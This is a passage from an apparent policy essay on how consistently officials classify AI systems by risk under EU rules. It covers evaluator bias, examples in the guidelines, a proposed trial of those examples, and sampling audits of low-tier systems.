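Evaluators who share a bias can agree and still be wrong. In Marino and colleagues' study, one of the six legal experts was consistently severe and another consistently lenient. Without those two, alpha would have risen from 0.651 to 0.786. An organisation can find unusually severe or lenient evaluators by having everyone assess the same systems, whose correct class experts have already agreed on, and comparing the results.

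Reference cases also help people learn. Schnitzer and colleagues' participants opened definitions and examples more often than any other help. Only six of the 67 who worked alone clicked on an expert's contact details, though many valued having an expert available. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) notes that the Commission's draft guidelines include examples of systems that should and should not be classified as high-risk. DIHK wants more examples for each sector. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* (2024) is an open collection of manually classified systems, though it predates the guidelines and marks some systems "unclear".

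Nobody seems to have tested whether the new examples make evaluators agree more. The Commission could do this with a small trial, giving 40 officials the same 30 descriptions and showing the examples to only half of them. It should run the trial before the guidelines become final, because everyone who follows a bad example will repeat its mistake. If officials all learn that translation tools are exempt, they will all agree to exempt a tool even if it mistranslates an applicant's income.

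Publishing the reasons for a rating does little to prevent mistakes, but it helps others find them. The US downgrades were unexplained, which made any mistakes in them hard to find. A useful explanation includes the facts that decided the risk class, such as whether staff see a score before they read the file, so that someone who works there can point out any that are wrong.

An outside auditor can check those facts directly. As with Canada's Level I systems, a small random sample from the lowest tiers is a good place to start. If 60 randomly chosen low-tier systems all turn out to be in the right tier, the auditor can be fairly confident that fewer than 5 percent of the rest are in the wrong one. But the auditor has to watch people use the systems, because rereading the forms won't reveal anything the first evaluator was never told.
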